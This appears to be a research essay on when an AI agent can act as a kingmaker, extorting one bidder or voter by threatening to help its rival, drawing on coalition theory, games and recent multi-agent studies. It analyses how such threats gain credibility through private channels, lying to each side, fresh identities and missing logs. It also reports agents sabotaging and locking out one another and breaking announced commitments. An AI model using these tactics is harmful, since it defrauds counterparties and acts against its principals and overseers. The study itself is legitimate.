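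*Refining Gamson* (Martin and Vanberg, 2026), the most recent test, covers 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 democracies and finds a looser link between seats and ministries than earlier studies did. Those studies treated each party's share as a separate number, although the shares in a government must add up to 100%. With a method that allows for this, a party with 4% more seats gets about 3% more ministries on average, so small parties do better than their size would suggest. The link also varies a good deal from one government to another. At the average rate, a party that brought 2 seats to a partner's 49 would get about 9% of the ministries, which is more than twice its proportional share but well under a third.

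One reason may be that small parties care who governs. A left-wing party that would hate to put the right in power has a high c, so under the bidding formula it gets little even if its votes are decisive. Parties also bargain over policy, and a small party may take concessions there instead of ministries. *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson’s Law* offers another explanation. In its model, everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority takes part in the negotiations, including groups within parties. In a coalition with exactly 51 votes, any of A's 49 members could bring it down as easily as either of C's two. If all 51 have the same claim, C's members get 2/51 between them.

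Laboratory experiments remove party loyalties and policy. In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004), three participants had to divide $30 by majority vote. Two had 45 votes each and the third had 9. The computer picked one participant's proposal at random, with probability proportional to votes, and all three voted on it. If it failed, they tried again with a new proposal. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners and were paid for one round chosen at random. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reported on 24 newcomers and 15 experienced participants under these rules. It pointed out that all three members of a group had equal bargaining power because any two made a majority.

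The participants behaved accordingly. Large blocs that made a proposal kept only about half the money and gave a small partner about as much as a large one, whereas Gamson's law predicts 17% for a small bloc that joins a large one. Experienced proposers also included the small bloc more often, 77% of the time compared with 47% for a large bloc. When Fréchette and colleagues gave every bloc the same chance of proposing, small blocs kept 52% of the money in the two-way deals they proposed.

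Older experiments with groups of three gave conflicting results. According to Kline, some found that the two weaker players united against the strongest and split the payoff according to their resources. Others found that all three pairs formed equally often and split the payoff evenly. Kline thought three design flaws could explain both patterns: the strongest player could win alone if nobody formed a coalition, participants had a reason to rush because the first pair to agree won, and the payoff meant little to them.

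In all of these experiments, the weakest player could join the winning side and share the prize. No laboratory study seems to have tested a third party that cannot win and can offer only its choice between the other two. Such a kingmaker may be able to get more than the small bloc did, because the two large blocs in that experiment were free to make a deal with each other instead.

### Threats to hand the win to someone else

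Some political parties have tried K's threat without an outside offer. Anthony Downs called these "blackmail parties" in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). They run for election to change another party's policies rather than to win. Such a party takes votes from the larger party closest to it, which helps that party's opponent, until the larger party gives way. Downs's example was the States' Rights Party of 1948, formed by southern Democrats who opposed their party's support for civil rights. It won four states, but the Democratic president, Harry Truman, was re-elected without them, so the party was not a kingmaker.

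A blackmail party usually prefers its target to the opponent it would be helping. If it carries out the threat, its supporters have to accept a worse government now in the hope of a better offer at a later election.

Players make a similar threat in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and a player wins by holding more than half of them. A player under attack may threaten to throw the game, that is, to help a third player win, unless the attacker withdraws. Rosen's *Diplomacy and Game Theory* gives the usual ranking of results, from best to worst, as a win, a draw (the fewer players share it, the better), survival while somebody else wins, and elimination. Under this ranking, a player who could survive has no reason to carry out a threat that would lead to its own elimination.

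Players therefore gain by seeming to hold grudges. If others believe an attack would make a player care more about revenge than survival, they have reason to take even a self-destructive threat seriously. But Rosen points out that everyone has the same incentive to seem this way. So most players assume the others have the usual preferences, and those with a real grudge may find nobody believes them.

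*Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide* (Birsan, 2004) advises players to treat an opponent who acts irrationally as a technique consistently as an enemy, and to look only at the moves. Birsan reports that many self-described wild players become rather conservative under steady pressure. The guide also calls revenge in a later round very bad behaviour. It advises players to make it known that they treat each game separately, because people who seem tied to the last game have fewer options in the next. A reputation for spite that might protect a player in one game can therefore lose them allies in another.

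Small powers in Diplomacy have leverage, but the advice to them is mostly about being useful. According to Playdiplomacy's *Lecture #15*, a small power can bargain when its units could decide a battle between two leaders, much as K can when L and R bid for its help. Late in the game, it is unlikely to get a share in a draw unless it holds a position that the others need to stop someone from winning outright. This advice comes from experienced players, and none of these guides includes a count of how often threats to throw a game succeed.

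## Where can an AI agent hold this position?

AI agents already close deals for companies. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them on a large scale to negotiate with suppliers, and that the contracts are binding. But a buyer and a supplier make only two parties, and a kingmaker needs two others to choose between. Even with three parties, K has leverage over L only if six conditions hold:

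1. K has no path of its own to winning.
2. K's action changes who wins.
3. L loses something that matters to it if R wins.
4. K can reach L.
5. L has reason to believe that K would act.
6. L has something it can hand over.

### A disqualified bidder

In this hypothetical case, a city wants a new ticketing system for its buses, and three firms, K, L and R, send AI agents to bid. The city disqualifies K over a missing document. L's bid now has 84 points out of 100 and R's has 80. The city publishes the scores and lets both firms revise their bids until Friday. K still owns the rights to a card reader that would add 6 points to either bid. If K licenses it to R alone, R finishes with 86 and wins. K's agent tells L's agent that K will do this unless L pays.

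All six conditions can hold here, but K would lose its leverage if any one of them changed. Suppose K's firm had appealed and might get back into the tender. Strengthening R's bid would then hurt K's own chances, and a bare threat fails if carrying it out would hurt K at all. R might offer enough to make up for this, but K would then be a competitor selling its own chance of winning.

The card reader matters only because it can reverse the result. If L led by 7 points, it would win anyway. L would also win, by 90 points to 86, if K had to license the reader to both firms. If another company sold an equally good reader, K's decision would make no difference.

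L must also have something to lose. If its factory were already full, losing the contract might cost it almost nothing. An AI agent can meet this condition without suffering. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents depend on completing tasks, on tools and on performance scores, so a threat to any of these can give an agent a reason to comply.

K can threaten L only if it has a way to send L a message and knows whom to threaten. If the city kept the bidders' names secret until it awarded the contract, K's agent wouldn't know whom to write to. Keeping only the scores secret would protect L less, because K could still tell each firm that K might help the other.

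L has good reason to believe K's threat if R has made an outside offer for the licence. After Friday, L can ignore it because R can no longer add the reader to its bid.

L's agent could pay for a licence that L doesn't need, at a price that depends on R's offer, or promise K's firm some of the installation work. But if L's agent is allowed to change only the price and delivery date of its own bid, it has nothing to give K. K would have to approach the people at L's firm instead.

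Companies do limit their agents in this way. Vladimir Keil's company, Lio, sells procurement agents. According to *a16z对话*, 鲍's Chinese report of an interview with Keil, customers approve every step at first. As they come to trust the agents, they let them settle deals worth thousands of dollars, and later tens or hundreds of thousands. Lio keeps people involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. So the sixth condition is most likely to fail for an agent acting alone in the largest contracts, where L would have the most to lose.

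### Four settings

The tender is one example of a market, but agents could also meet in committees, contests and shared projects. Nobody appears to have counted how often each condition fails, so the last column gives a judgement based on how these systems usually work.

| Setting | What winning means | What L could concede | Condition that most often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Getting the contract, item or customer | Money or a subcontract | K can reach L |
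| Committees and votes | Getting one's proposal or candidate adopted | A change to the proposal, or a vote on another matter | K's action changes who wins |
| Contests | Having one's output selected | Part of the fee or of the follow-up work | K's action changes who wins |
| Shared projects | Having one's version of the work go ahead | Data, computing time or a share of the work | L loses by it |

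Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the company ran among its employees in December 2025. Each of the 69 participants had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents never went back to their owners for approval, even in a bidding war.

A kingmaker could have appeared in Anthropic's market. Suppose L will pay up to $70 for a ruby, and R wants it more but has only $60 left. K has $15, too little to buy the ruby, but if K spends it on R's old lamp, R can bid $75 and win. K could message L and demand money not to buy the lamp, and L's agent would be able to pay. But L would lose only a bargain, and probably a small one, since the median item in the market sold for $12.

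In many markets, K couldn't send L a message. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), each agent ran in a separate session. In the basic setup, the agents saw only overall market figures and did not know how many opponents they had. But closing private channels may not isolate agents completely. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulated market where sellers matched one another's prices through a public listings board.

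One of the games Yao and colleagues studied also fails the second condition. Agents bid for network capacity and receive it in proportion to their bids. If L bids 5, R bids 4 and K bids 1, they get 50%, 40% and 10%. If K raises its bid to 11, L's share falls to 25% and R's to 20%. K can hurt both, but it can't favour one over the other.

### When one vote decides

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a member of its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI the region's first digital director with voting rights. *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial decisions. The government notice *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* reports that SKAI has since taken part in a board meeting. NEAR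 Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out plans for an AI delegate that would vote on people's behalf in the governance of a blockchain network. One commenter urged the foundation to limit how much voting power people could give the delegate.

A vote gives K leverage only when it can change the result. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges vote on whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct. Only 16.2% of the decisions were 4–3, where one judge switching sides would have changed the result.

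A 4–3 vote also has four possible kingmakers, because any member of the majority could reverse it by switching. R needs only one of them, so L would have to pay all four. As with two kingmakers, that can cost L more than winning is worth.

With an even number of voters, the result can also depend on the rule for ties. If six judges vote and a tie counts as a rejection, one judge can overturn a 4–2 approval by switching, but not a 4–2 rejection.

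Agents can be wrong about who holds the deciding vote. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of nine to 25 agents elect a leader. In one election, an agent announced that Agent 6, "with 3 votes, holds the decisive balance". But a candidate needed three quarters of the votes to win, which is nine in a group of 12. Three votes could decide between two candidates in that group only if each candidate had six other votes, which would require 15 votes in total.

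In general, suppose a candidate needs t votes out of N and K controls k of them. K can choose between two candidates only if each already has at least t − k votes, so

2(t − k) + k ≤ N, which simplifies to k ≥ 2t − N.

If 51 votes out of 100 are enough to win, K needs only two votes, as C had in the earlier example with blocs of 49, 49 and 2. If a win takes nine votes out of twelve, K needs six, and a bloc of that size would probably have its own candidate. A threshold that high would let any four agents stop the group from electing anyone, but they couldn't give the win to R.

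### Contests and shared projects

In a contest, the judges choose the winner, so a beaten contestant usually can't affect who wins. Shu's programs came from seven AI models and were judged by different models, so a losing model had no say in which of the others did best. It might have had a say if the contestants had judged each other's work. AI agents may well be given such judging jobs, since *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) lists choosing among other systems' outputs as one of the collective decisions they may face.

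A contestant or outside specialist could also affect the result by contributing to someone else's entry. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a marketplace in which teams of agents compete to supply a complete solution, and the winning team divides up the work. Suppose L's team is ahead of R's but would fall behind if a specialist agent with no team joined R's. The specialist could demand a share of L's work in return for not joining. The city's tender would have the same structure if K had a skill to offer instead of a card reader.

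K's choice can matter in a shared project because K can't help everybody. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) assumes that an agent can join only one group at a time because of limits on computing budgets, on how often an agent can call a service and on how much text it can process at once. If two groups need the same agent, its choice could decide which of them succeeds.

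But the other agents may not need K. Guo and colleagues give an example of three agents with different skills, in which working together improves the result but has a drawback. By their formula, the best pair has a joint value of about 0.24, while each agent alone has a value of at least 0.30, so none would lose anything if the other two refused to help.

Agents can depend on one another more in software projects. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, the typical agent running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview wrote most of the code in its own files, so others might need that agent to finish a component. But the agents kept their code in a shared repository, where the others could still use what it had already written. K would have a stronger hold if it controlled data or computing power that nobody else could access.

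Even an agent that everyone needs has no leverage over L unless R's success would hurt L. In a shared project, L and R often work for the same principal, so R's success may not hurt L.

### When one principal owns all the agents

Smith and colleagues distinguish between agents that different principals deploy for different purposes and a team that one principal deploys for a joint task. Anthropic tested such a team when it gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and Anthropic benefited no matter which agent found a flaw. If K had told L that it would help R instead, K would only have been offering to help a colleague, and L would have had no reason to give K anything to prevent it.

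Agents may still take sides when they have nothing to gain. In the leader elections run by Del Giudice and colleagues, the whole group succeeded if it agreed on any leader. Yet when the researchers told agents which family of AI models each belonged to, the agents formed factions along those lines, even when the labels were false. Across two games, factions formed in all 24 experiments with these labels and in none of the 12 without them. One agent said it switched its vote because backing a leader from another family would weaken "our collective influence". A principal therefore can't assume that its agents will be neutral just because it has given them no reason to favor anyone.

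A principal can also create rivals by giving its agents conflicting tasks. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. They sabotaged one another's work. In many runs one agent locked the others out of the machine, and in other runs some agents gave up.

Suppose one of the three agents gives up on its own language but keeps its administrator rights. It could decide which language wins by locking out either of the others. It could then demand that L keep some of its code, or hand over part of the remaining work, in return for not locking L out. All six conditions could hold even though the three agents have the same owner.

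## What would an AI agent gain or lose by helping the rival?

The forced-stalemate argument assumes that K would rather draw than lose and doesn't care which opponent wins. Tournament scoring gives card players the first preference, and they have the second if they care only about their own score. An AI agent's aims can come from the rule that scores its results, its model's training, its prompt (its written instructions), and its principal's interests. These can conflict. Most of them make it harder for the agent to force a draw, but some make a demand for payment easier to believe.

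### What the scoring rule rewards

Suppose K's agent gets a score at the end of the contest and pursues nothing else.

| Scoring rule | Does K have a motive to threaten? | What follow-through costs K |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and a draw is shared | Yes, to get the draw | Nothing |
| Winner takes all, and a draw pays nothing | No | Nothing |
| Prizes by place | Yes, if L can help K to a better place | Nothing, unless acting changes K's own place |
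| Own profit | Yes, to get money | Fees and lost business, less whatever R pays |

K is in the position that the argument describes only because the contest can end in a shared draw, and few of the contests that AI agents enter can. A city awards its ticketing contract to one bidder, and a committee adopts one proposal. K could demand money instead, but money wouldn't help an agent whose score counts only wins. If the disqualified bidder's agent scores 1 for winning the contract and 0 otherwise, it will score 0 whatever L pays, so it has no reason to write to L.

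When prizes depend on finishing place, K is often no longer indifferent. Suppose the prizes are 10, 4 and 0. If K is second and helping R win would push K down to third, K would lose 4 by carrying out its threat, so L can ignore a bare threat. If K is third and helping R would drop L to last place, K would gain 4, so it would help R unless L paid it more than 4. K is indifferent only if it finishes in the same place whether or not it helps R.

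Such prizes can also let L make a concession without losing anything. If K is third and R is second, L may be able to help K overtake R and still finish first. K gains 4, R loses 4 and L's prize stays the same, so L should agree even if it thinks K is probably bluffing.

An agent that pursues its own profit behaves like K in the bidding model.

### How game-playing programs break ties

A game-playing program has to choose a move even when two moves are equally good for it. The usual method for games with three or more players is maxⁿ, which applies backward induction to all the players' scores. Luckhardt and Irani introduced it in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (1986), and *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) still calls it the canonical approach.

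Two moves that give one player the same score can give the other players different scores, as *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) points out. Luckhardt and Irani had written that "it does not matter which move is selected" in a tie, because each way of breaking it leads to an equilibrium. In Sturtevant and Bowling's example, player 1 chooses a branch and player 2 then chooses between two results. The numbers are the scores of players 1, 2 and 3.

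| Player 1's choice | Player 2's options | Player 2 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Branch a | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 5) |
| Branch b | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2) |
| Branch c | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | Either, since both give player 2 a score of 4 |

If player 2 breaks the tie in favour of (6, 4, 0), player 1 should choose branch c and will score highest. If player 1 knows that player 2 would pick (1, 4, 5), it should choose branch b instead, and player 2 scores highest. If player 1 wrongly expects (6, 4, 0) and chooses branch c, player 3 scores highest. Any of the three can therefore win, depending on how player 2 breaks the tie and what player 1 believes about it.

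Programmers traditionally have maxⁿ take the first of the tied moves to save computing time. If K is such a program, whether it helps R depends on whether its code lists "act" or "pass" first. The calculation doesn't include K's announcement or who refused the draw, so p and q are either both 1 or both 0. R turns down the draw and wins if both are 1, and L does so if both are 0. K can't force a stalemate in either case, because it would have to respond differently to a refusal by L than to one by R.

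When L is the program, its method of search decides how it responds to a threat:

- Under maxⁿ with a fixed rule for ties, L assumes that K will certainly act or certainly pass, depending on the order of the moves.
- Luckhardt and Irani also tried averaging the scores of tied moves. This is the same as setting p at one half, so L accepts a draw only if it is worth at least half a win.
- "Paranoid" search assumes that all the other players have combined against the one whose move it is. L then treats K's follow-through as certain and accepts any draw that is worth more than a loss.

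Sturtevant and Bowling considered the paranoid assumption too pessimistic, since under it opponents sacrifice their own scores just to hurt one player. Their alternative, soft-maxⁿ, keeps every result that a tied player might choose. L would then see that refusing could lead to either a win or a loss, but it would still need a rule for weighing the two.

They also measured how much a wrong guess about other players' aims can hurt a player's results. Their programs played three-player Spades, in which players bid how many tricks they will take, with all the cards visible. Each extra trick earns one point, but a player loses 100 points for every ten. One type of program tried to avoid extra tricks, and the other tried to take as many tricks as possible. When both types had correct information about each other's aims, the cautious type won 75% of 600 games. When each type played as if everybody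 shared its own aim, the cautious type won only 44%, even though its aim suited the rules better.

### Language models that favour one side

Most current agents run on language models, which don't choose by taking the first move on a list. They may still lean towards one opponent. The best evidence comes from *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven AI players with anonymised names hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. These voters can no longer win, but if four of them split evenly, the fifth decides the result. They can't demand a draw, because the program breaks any tie at random.

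Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and looked at those in which the two finalists came from different providers, meaning the companies that make the models. A voter was 8.3 percentage points likelier to back a finalist from its own provider than voters from other providers were, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8. The size of the preference differed by provider:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from voters of the same provider | Chance of a gap this large without any real preference |
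|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Below 0.1% |
| Google | 10.4 points | 13% |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 12% |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 18% |

Only the OpenAI figure is clearly above zero. The Google and xAI estimates are fairly large but too imprecise to rule out chance. Murphy also cautions that the game had low stakes because the models received no explicit reward for winning.

A lean of this kind weakens the forced stalemate. Suppose K would otherwise toss a coin but shares a provider with R, so it helps R 58% of the time *no matter who refused*. If a draw is worth half a win, R does better to refuse it and take the 58% chance. The same is true of L if K leans towards L instead. Both can accept the draw only if it is worth at least 58% of a win to whichever of them K favours. When K favours R, L also has no reason to pay K, because a payment wouldn't change the 58%.

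The bidding model gives a different answer, because in it money can outweigh K's preference. If K values a win for R at 5, the effect is the same as cutting K's cost of helping R by 5. In the earlier example, where the contest is worth 80 to R and helping R costs K 10, L would have to pay 75 instead of 70.

Eliminated players might also want revenge on whoever had crossed them, but revenge doesn't always favor one finalist over the other. In the sample game that Murphy prints, both finalists had voted against the same player in rounds two and three, so McCarthy's revenge rule would have given that player little reason to prefer either of them.

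A prompt can also give agents favourites. In leader elections run by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents that saw family labels split into factions. The researchers scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from about 0 (no match beyond chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores were 0.24 to 0.53 with true labels, 0.18 to 0.35 with shuffled labels, and 0.08 or less with no labels. Factions also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, so the agents weren't just relying on the models' reputations.

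The labels made the groups worse at their tasks. Across the cooperative games, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens (small chunks of text). Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

These results seem to conflict with Murphy's, since Murphy's voters saw only anonymised names and still showed a preference. They may have favoured speeches that resembled what they would have written. Del Giudice and colleagues checked for something similar by measuring how much probability each model gave to messages from its own family and from others, and found only a small gap. But they used a handful of open-weight models, and a lean of eight points may be too small to split a group into factions. Hiding labels should therefore reduce favouritism but may not remove it.

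### Would a model pay to punish a refusal?

If carrying out the threat would leave K worse off, K's bare threat is credible only if K would accept that loss to punish a refusal. Economists study this willingness with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers.

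*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) asked six models for the lowest share a responder should accept, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The answers imply how much money a responder should be willing to give up to punish a low offer. Rejecting an offer of 10% of $100 costs the responder $10 and the proposer $90, or about 11 cents for each dollar the proposer loses.

| Model | Lowest acceptable share, on average | Implied price per dollar of harm |
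|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.2 cents |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 11 cents |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 13 cents |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 16% | 20 cents |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 57 cents |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 88 cents |

If helping R costs K $10 and L $100, K pays 10 cents for each dollar of harm to L. On these averages, five of the six models would follow through, and GPT-5 mini would not. A bare threat from any of those five would be credible even though carrying it out leaves K worse off, which gives K a stronger position than an agent that cares only about money.

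This willingness to give up money may disappear when the stakes are high. In Araujo and Uhlig's fitted results, the lowest share DeepSeek would accept falls from about 24% at $10 to 4% at $10,000, and Gemma's falls from 20% to 3%. At $10,000, then, neither would give up 10 cents per dollar by rejecting an offer. Most of the models were also small, and they stated a minimum instead of responding to an actual offer.

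The wording of a prompt can shift these decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment that used prompts to induce sadness or disgust in models before showing them a series of unfair offers. Most models rejected more of the offers than they did after a neutral prompt, as people do in similar experiments. The models may have learned this pattern from published accounts of the ultimatum game, so it may not carry over to a less familiar contest.

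Some models also give up points to hold back a competitor. In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025), eight models chose how to allocate points to themselves and another model. Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that heavily penalized the other model, even when this lowered its own score. A Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. Mistral Small consistently chose cooperative options and explained its choices in terms of fairness.

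Even the milder choices could be competitive. In one version, a model could take 5 points and give the other model 7, or take 4 and give it 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always chose the second option, giving up one point so that the other model would get five fewer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues list its explanation as an example of non-envious reasoning, although the explanation mentions a "competitive edge". The prompt had presented the task as an evaluation, which gave some reason to think that relative scores mattered.

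Neither experiment had a third player, so applying their results to K is risky. Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players equal at zero, but helping R only replaces one winner with another. A K that dislikes unequal results therefore gains nothing by helping R. A K that wants to stay close to the leader also gains nothing, because R ends up as far ahead as L was. Following through appeals only to a K that wants to punish *L in particular* for refusing.

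### Promises and new model versions

K's promise to hold back if L gives in matters as much as its threat. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting alone. In the last round, a player who defects faces no retaliation.

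Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round of Affonso's cooperation games, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. If this behavior carries over, L could trust Claude more than Gemini to keep a bargain after taking the money. L would then be willing to pay Claude more, because the most L would pay is (p − r)V, where r is the chance that K takes the money and helps R anyway. A cooperative agent could therefore extort more effectively, if it were willing to make the threat at all.

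Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated after an opponent had defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that they would act as the K that the forced stalemate needs, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also protects a player's own score. It doesn't show that a model would punish an opponent when it gains nothing by doing so. The categories aren't sharp either. Affonso classes GPT-4.1 as a "strict reciprocator" and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder, although GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8%.

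What L learns about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Cooperation fell from 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models. A person's reputation for keeping threats and promises can last for years, but an agent's may become worthless when its principal switches to a new model, even if the agent keeps the same name and account.

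### When the agent's score leaves out the principal's losses

A principal usually cares about more than one contest. Suppose K's firm, the disqualified bidder in the city's tender, also earns 30 from selling card readers to L in other cities. R offers 20 for the licence, but L would stop buying from K's firm if R won with it, so helping R win would leave the firm 10 worse off. If the firm's owner were negotiating in person, L could be fairly confident that the owner would turn R down.

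But the firm may score its agent only on income from this tender. The agent then counts the 20 from R but not the 30 the firm would lose, so it has a reason to help R that the firm doesn't share. This makes the agent's threat more credible than the firm's own would be. An agent that pursued the firm's total profit would help R only for more than 30, and its bare threat would fail, as it would for any K that loses by carrying it out.

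A prompt that names the principal may not be enough to align the agent with that principal. When Araujo and Uhlig told Llama 3.3 70B to divide $10 with another AI on its own behalf, its fitted offer was about 92% of the money. When the model advised a person in the same position, the offer dropped to about 20%. Naming a human principal made this model much less generous, but it didn't specify which of that person's other interests the model should protect.

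## How do communication and commitment differ between AI agents and players?

Players at a card table all hear a threat, know who made it and often meet again. An AI agent may have to send its threat to one other agent at a time, under a name that its principal can drop the next day. But it may be able to hand its decision to a program that the others can inspect, which a card player can't do.

### Messages

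The forced stalemate works only if L knows that R has accepted and R knows that K will otherwise pass. At a table, one announcement is enough to give both players this knowledge.

Agents often talk in pairs, and K could send L a threat through either of two existing protocols. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), built to let agents work together, mainly supports exchanges between two agents, according to *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Under A2A, an agent's "card" lists its skills and address, so K could find L and write to it. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol has separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026).

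K is harder to believe when agents talk in private pairs. Suppose K tells L, in the earlier bidding example, that R has offered K 80 for its help and that L must pay K 70 to stop it from accepting. If the offer is real, K will take it unless L pays. If K made it up, K would lose 10 by helping R for nothing, so it will pass. Winning is worth 100 to L, so L should pay only if it is at least 70% sure that the offer exists. L would have no such doubt if R had made the offer in front of everyone.

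Talking in pairs also makes K harder to catch. If K tells L that R has accepted the draw, and tells R that L has, only someone who sees both conversations will notice the lie. *AgentRFC* (2026) points out that A2A doesn't require anyone to keep records, so an operator may have none to check. A log would let L prove that K had threatened it. But if K had access to the log, it could also show its next target what happened to the last one that refused.

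L's agent may also be able to consult its principal, whereas a card player has nobody to ask. The principal could complain to K's firm or to the operator, but it could also raise the agent's spending limit, which would give K more to take. K can prevent consultation by delaying its threat. In the city's tender, L's agent would have to decide alone if the threat arrived five minutes before Friday's deadline.

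### Names and memory

K's threats and promises are both less credible if K can easily change its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it business. It can protect that reputation, or cheat once for a large gain and start again from a worse position. If the agent loses little by starting again and can do so quickly, reputation may not keep it honest.

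K could cheat by taking L's payment, helping R anyway and returning under another name. The most L should pay is (p − r)V, where V is the value of the prize, p is the chance that K helps R if L refuses to pay, and r is the chance that K helps R after being paid. If V is 100 and p is 0.6, raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers that limit from 50 to 20.

New names also make K less likely to follow through. In the earlier example with two victims, a punishment costs the victim 5 and the extorter 1, and each victim at first sees a 10% chance that the extorter is tough. If a weak extorter that backs down can return under a new name that again looks 10% likely to be tough, the second victim will pay it 0.5. Punishing the first victim is then worthwhile only if the second victim will pay 1.5, which requires the second victim to see a 30% chance that the extorter is tough. In equilibrium, weak extorters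 now punish about 26% of refusals instead of 44%, and the first victim's total risk of being punished for refusing falls from 50% to 33%.

However, a permanent name also makes K easier to punish, because everyone can identify it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that an agent can build a reputation for costly threats only if it can escape later punishment.

In January 2025, agents had no way to authenticate one another comparable to the systems that verify users, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Developers have since proposed such systems. ERC-8004, an August 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain (a shared public ledger), includes registries for agents' identities and reputations. But Gatta and colleagues point out that anyone can still create a new identity there at fairly low cost.

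Even if K keeps the same name, it may not remember what it threatened. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance of an agent as its software and model plus its current state, memory and history. If the instance that made the threat shuts down without saving its memory, its replacement won't know that L refused. But if L forgets its first payment, K benefits, because L can't take that payment into account when K demands a second.

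### A model's record as a reputation

An agent with no history of its own may run on a model that has one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for attributes that distinguish groups of agents but not individual agents. The name of the underlying model could be one. Thousands of copies would then add to the same record, which L could check before first meeting K. K's principal could escape a bad record only by switching models.

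Such a record is useful only if the model behaves similarly from one contest to the next. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 never went against its announcements in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. L would therefore need a record from contests much like its own.

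In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others ignored them, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. An L that runs on a different model from K might therefore ignore K's threat, even if K intends to carry it out.

Language models may also make poor use of a stranger's record. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They scaled the payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 universal cooperation:

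| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game, with no help | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with their past play shown | 0.32 |
| The same, with the past play of earlier partners also shown | 0.23 |
| The same partner every round | 0.59 |
| Enforceable contracts | 0.80 |

The models did much better with a partner they had met than with one they had only read about. Tewolde and colleagues did not test threats, but if the same is true there, K's reputation would work best on targets K has already faced.

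### Programs that read each other

If L can read the program that will make K's decision, it may not need a reputation to go by. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program, and every program can read the others before it acts. This one plays the prisoner's dilemma:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
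```

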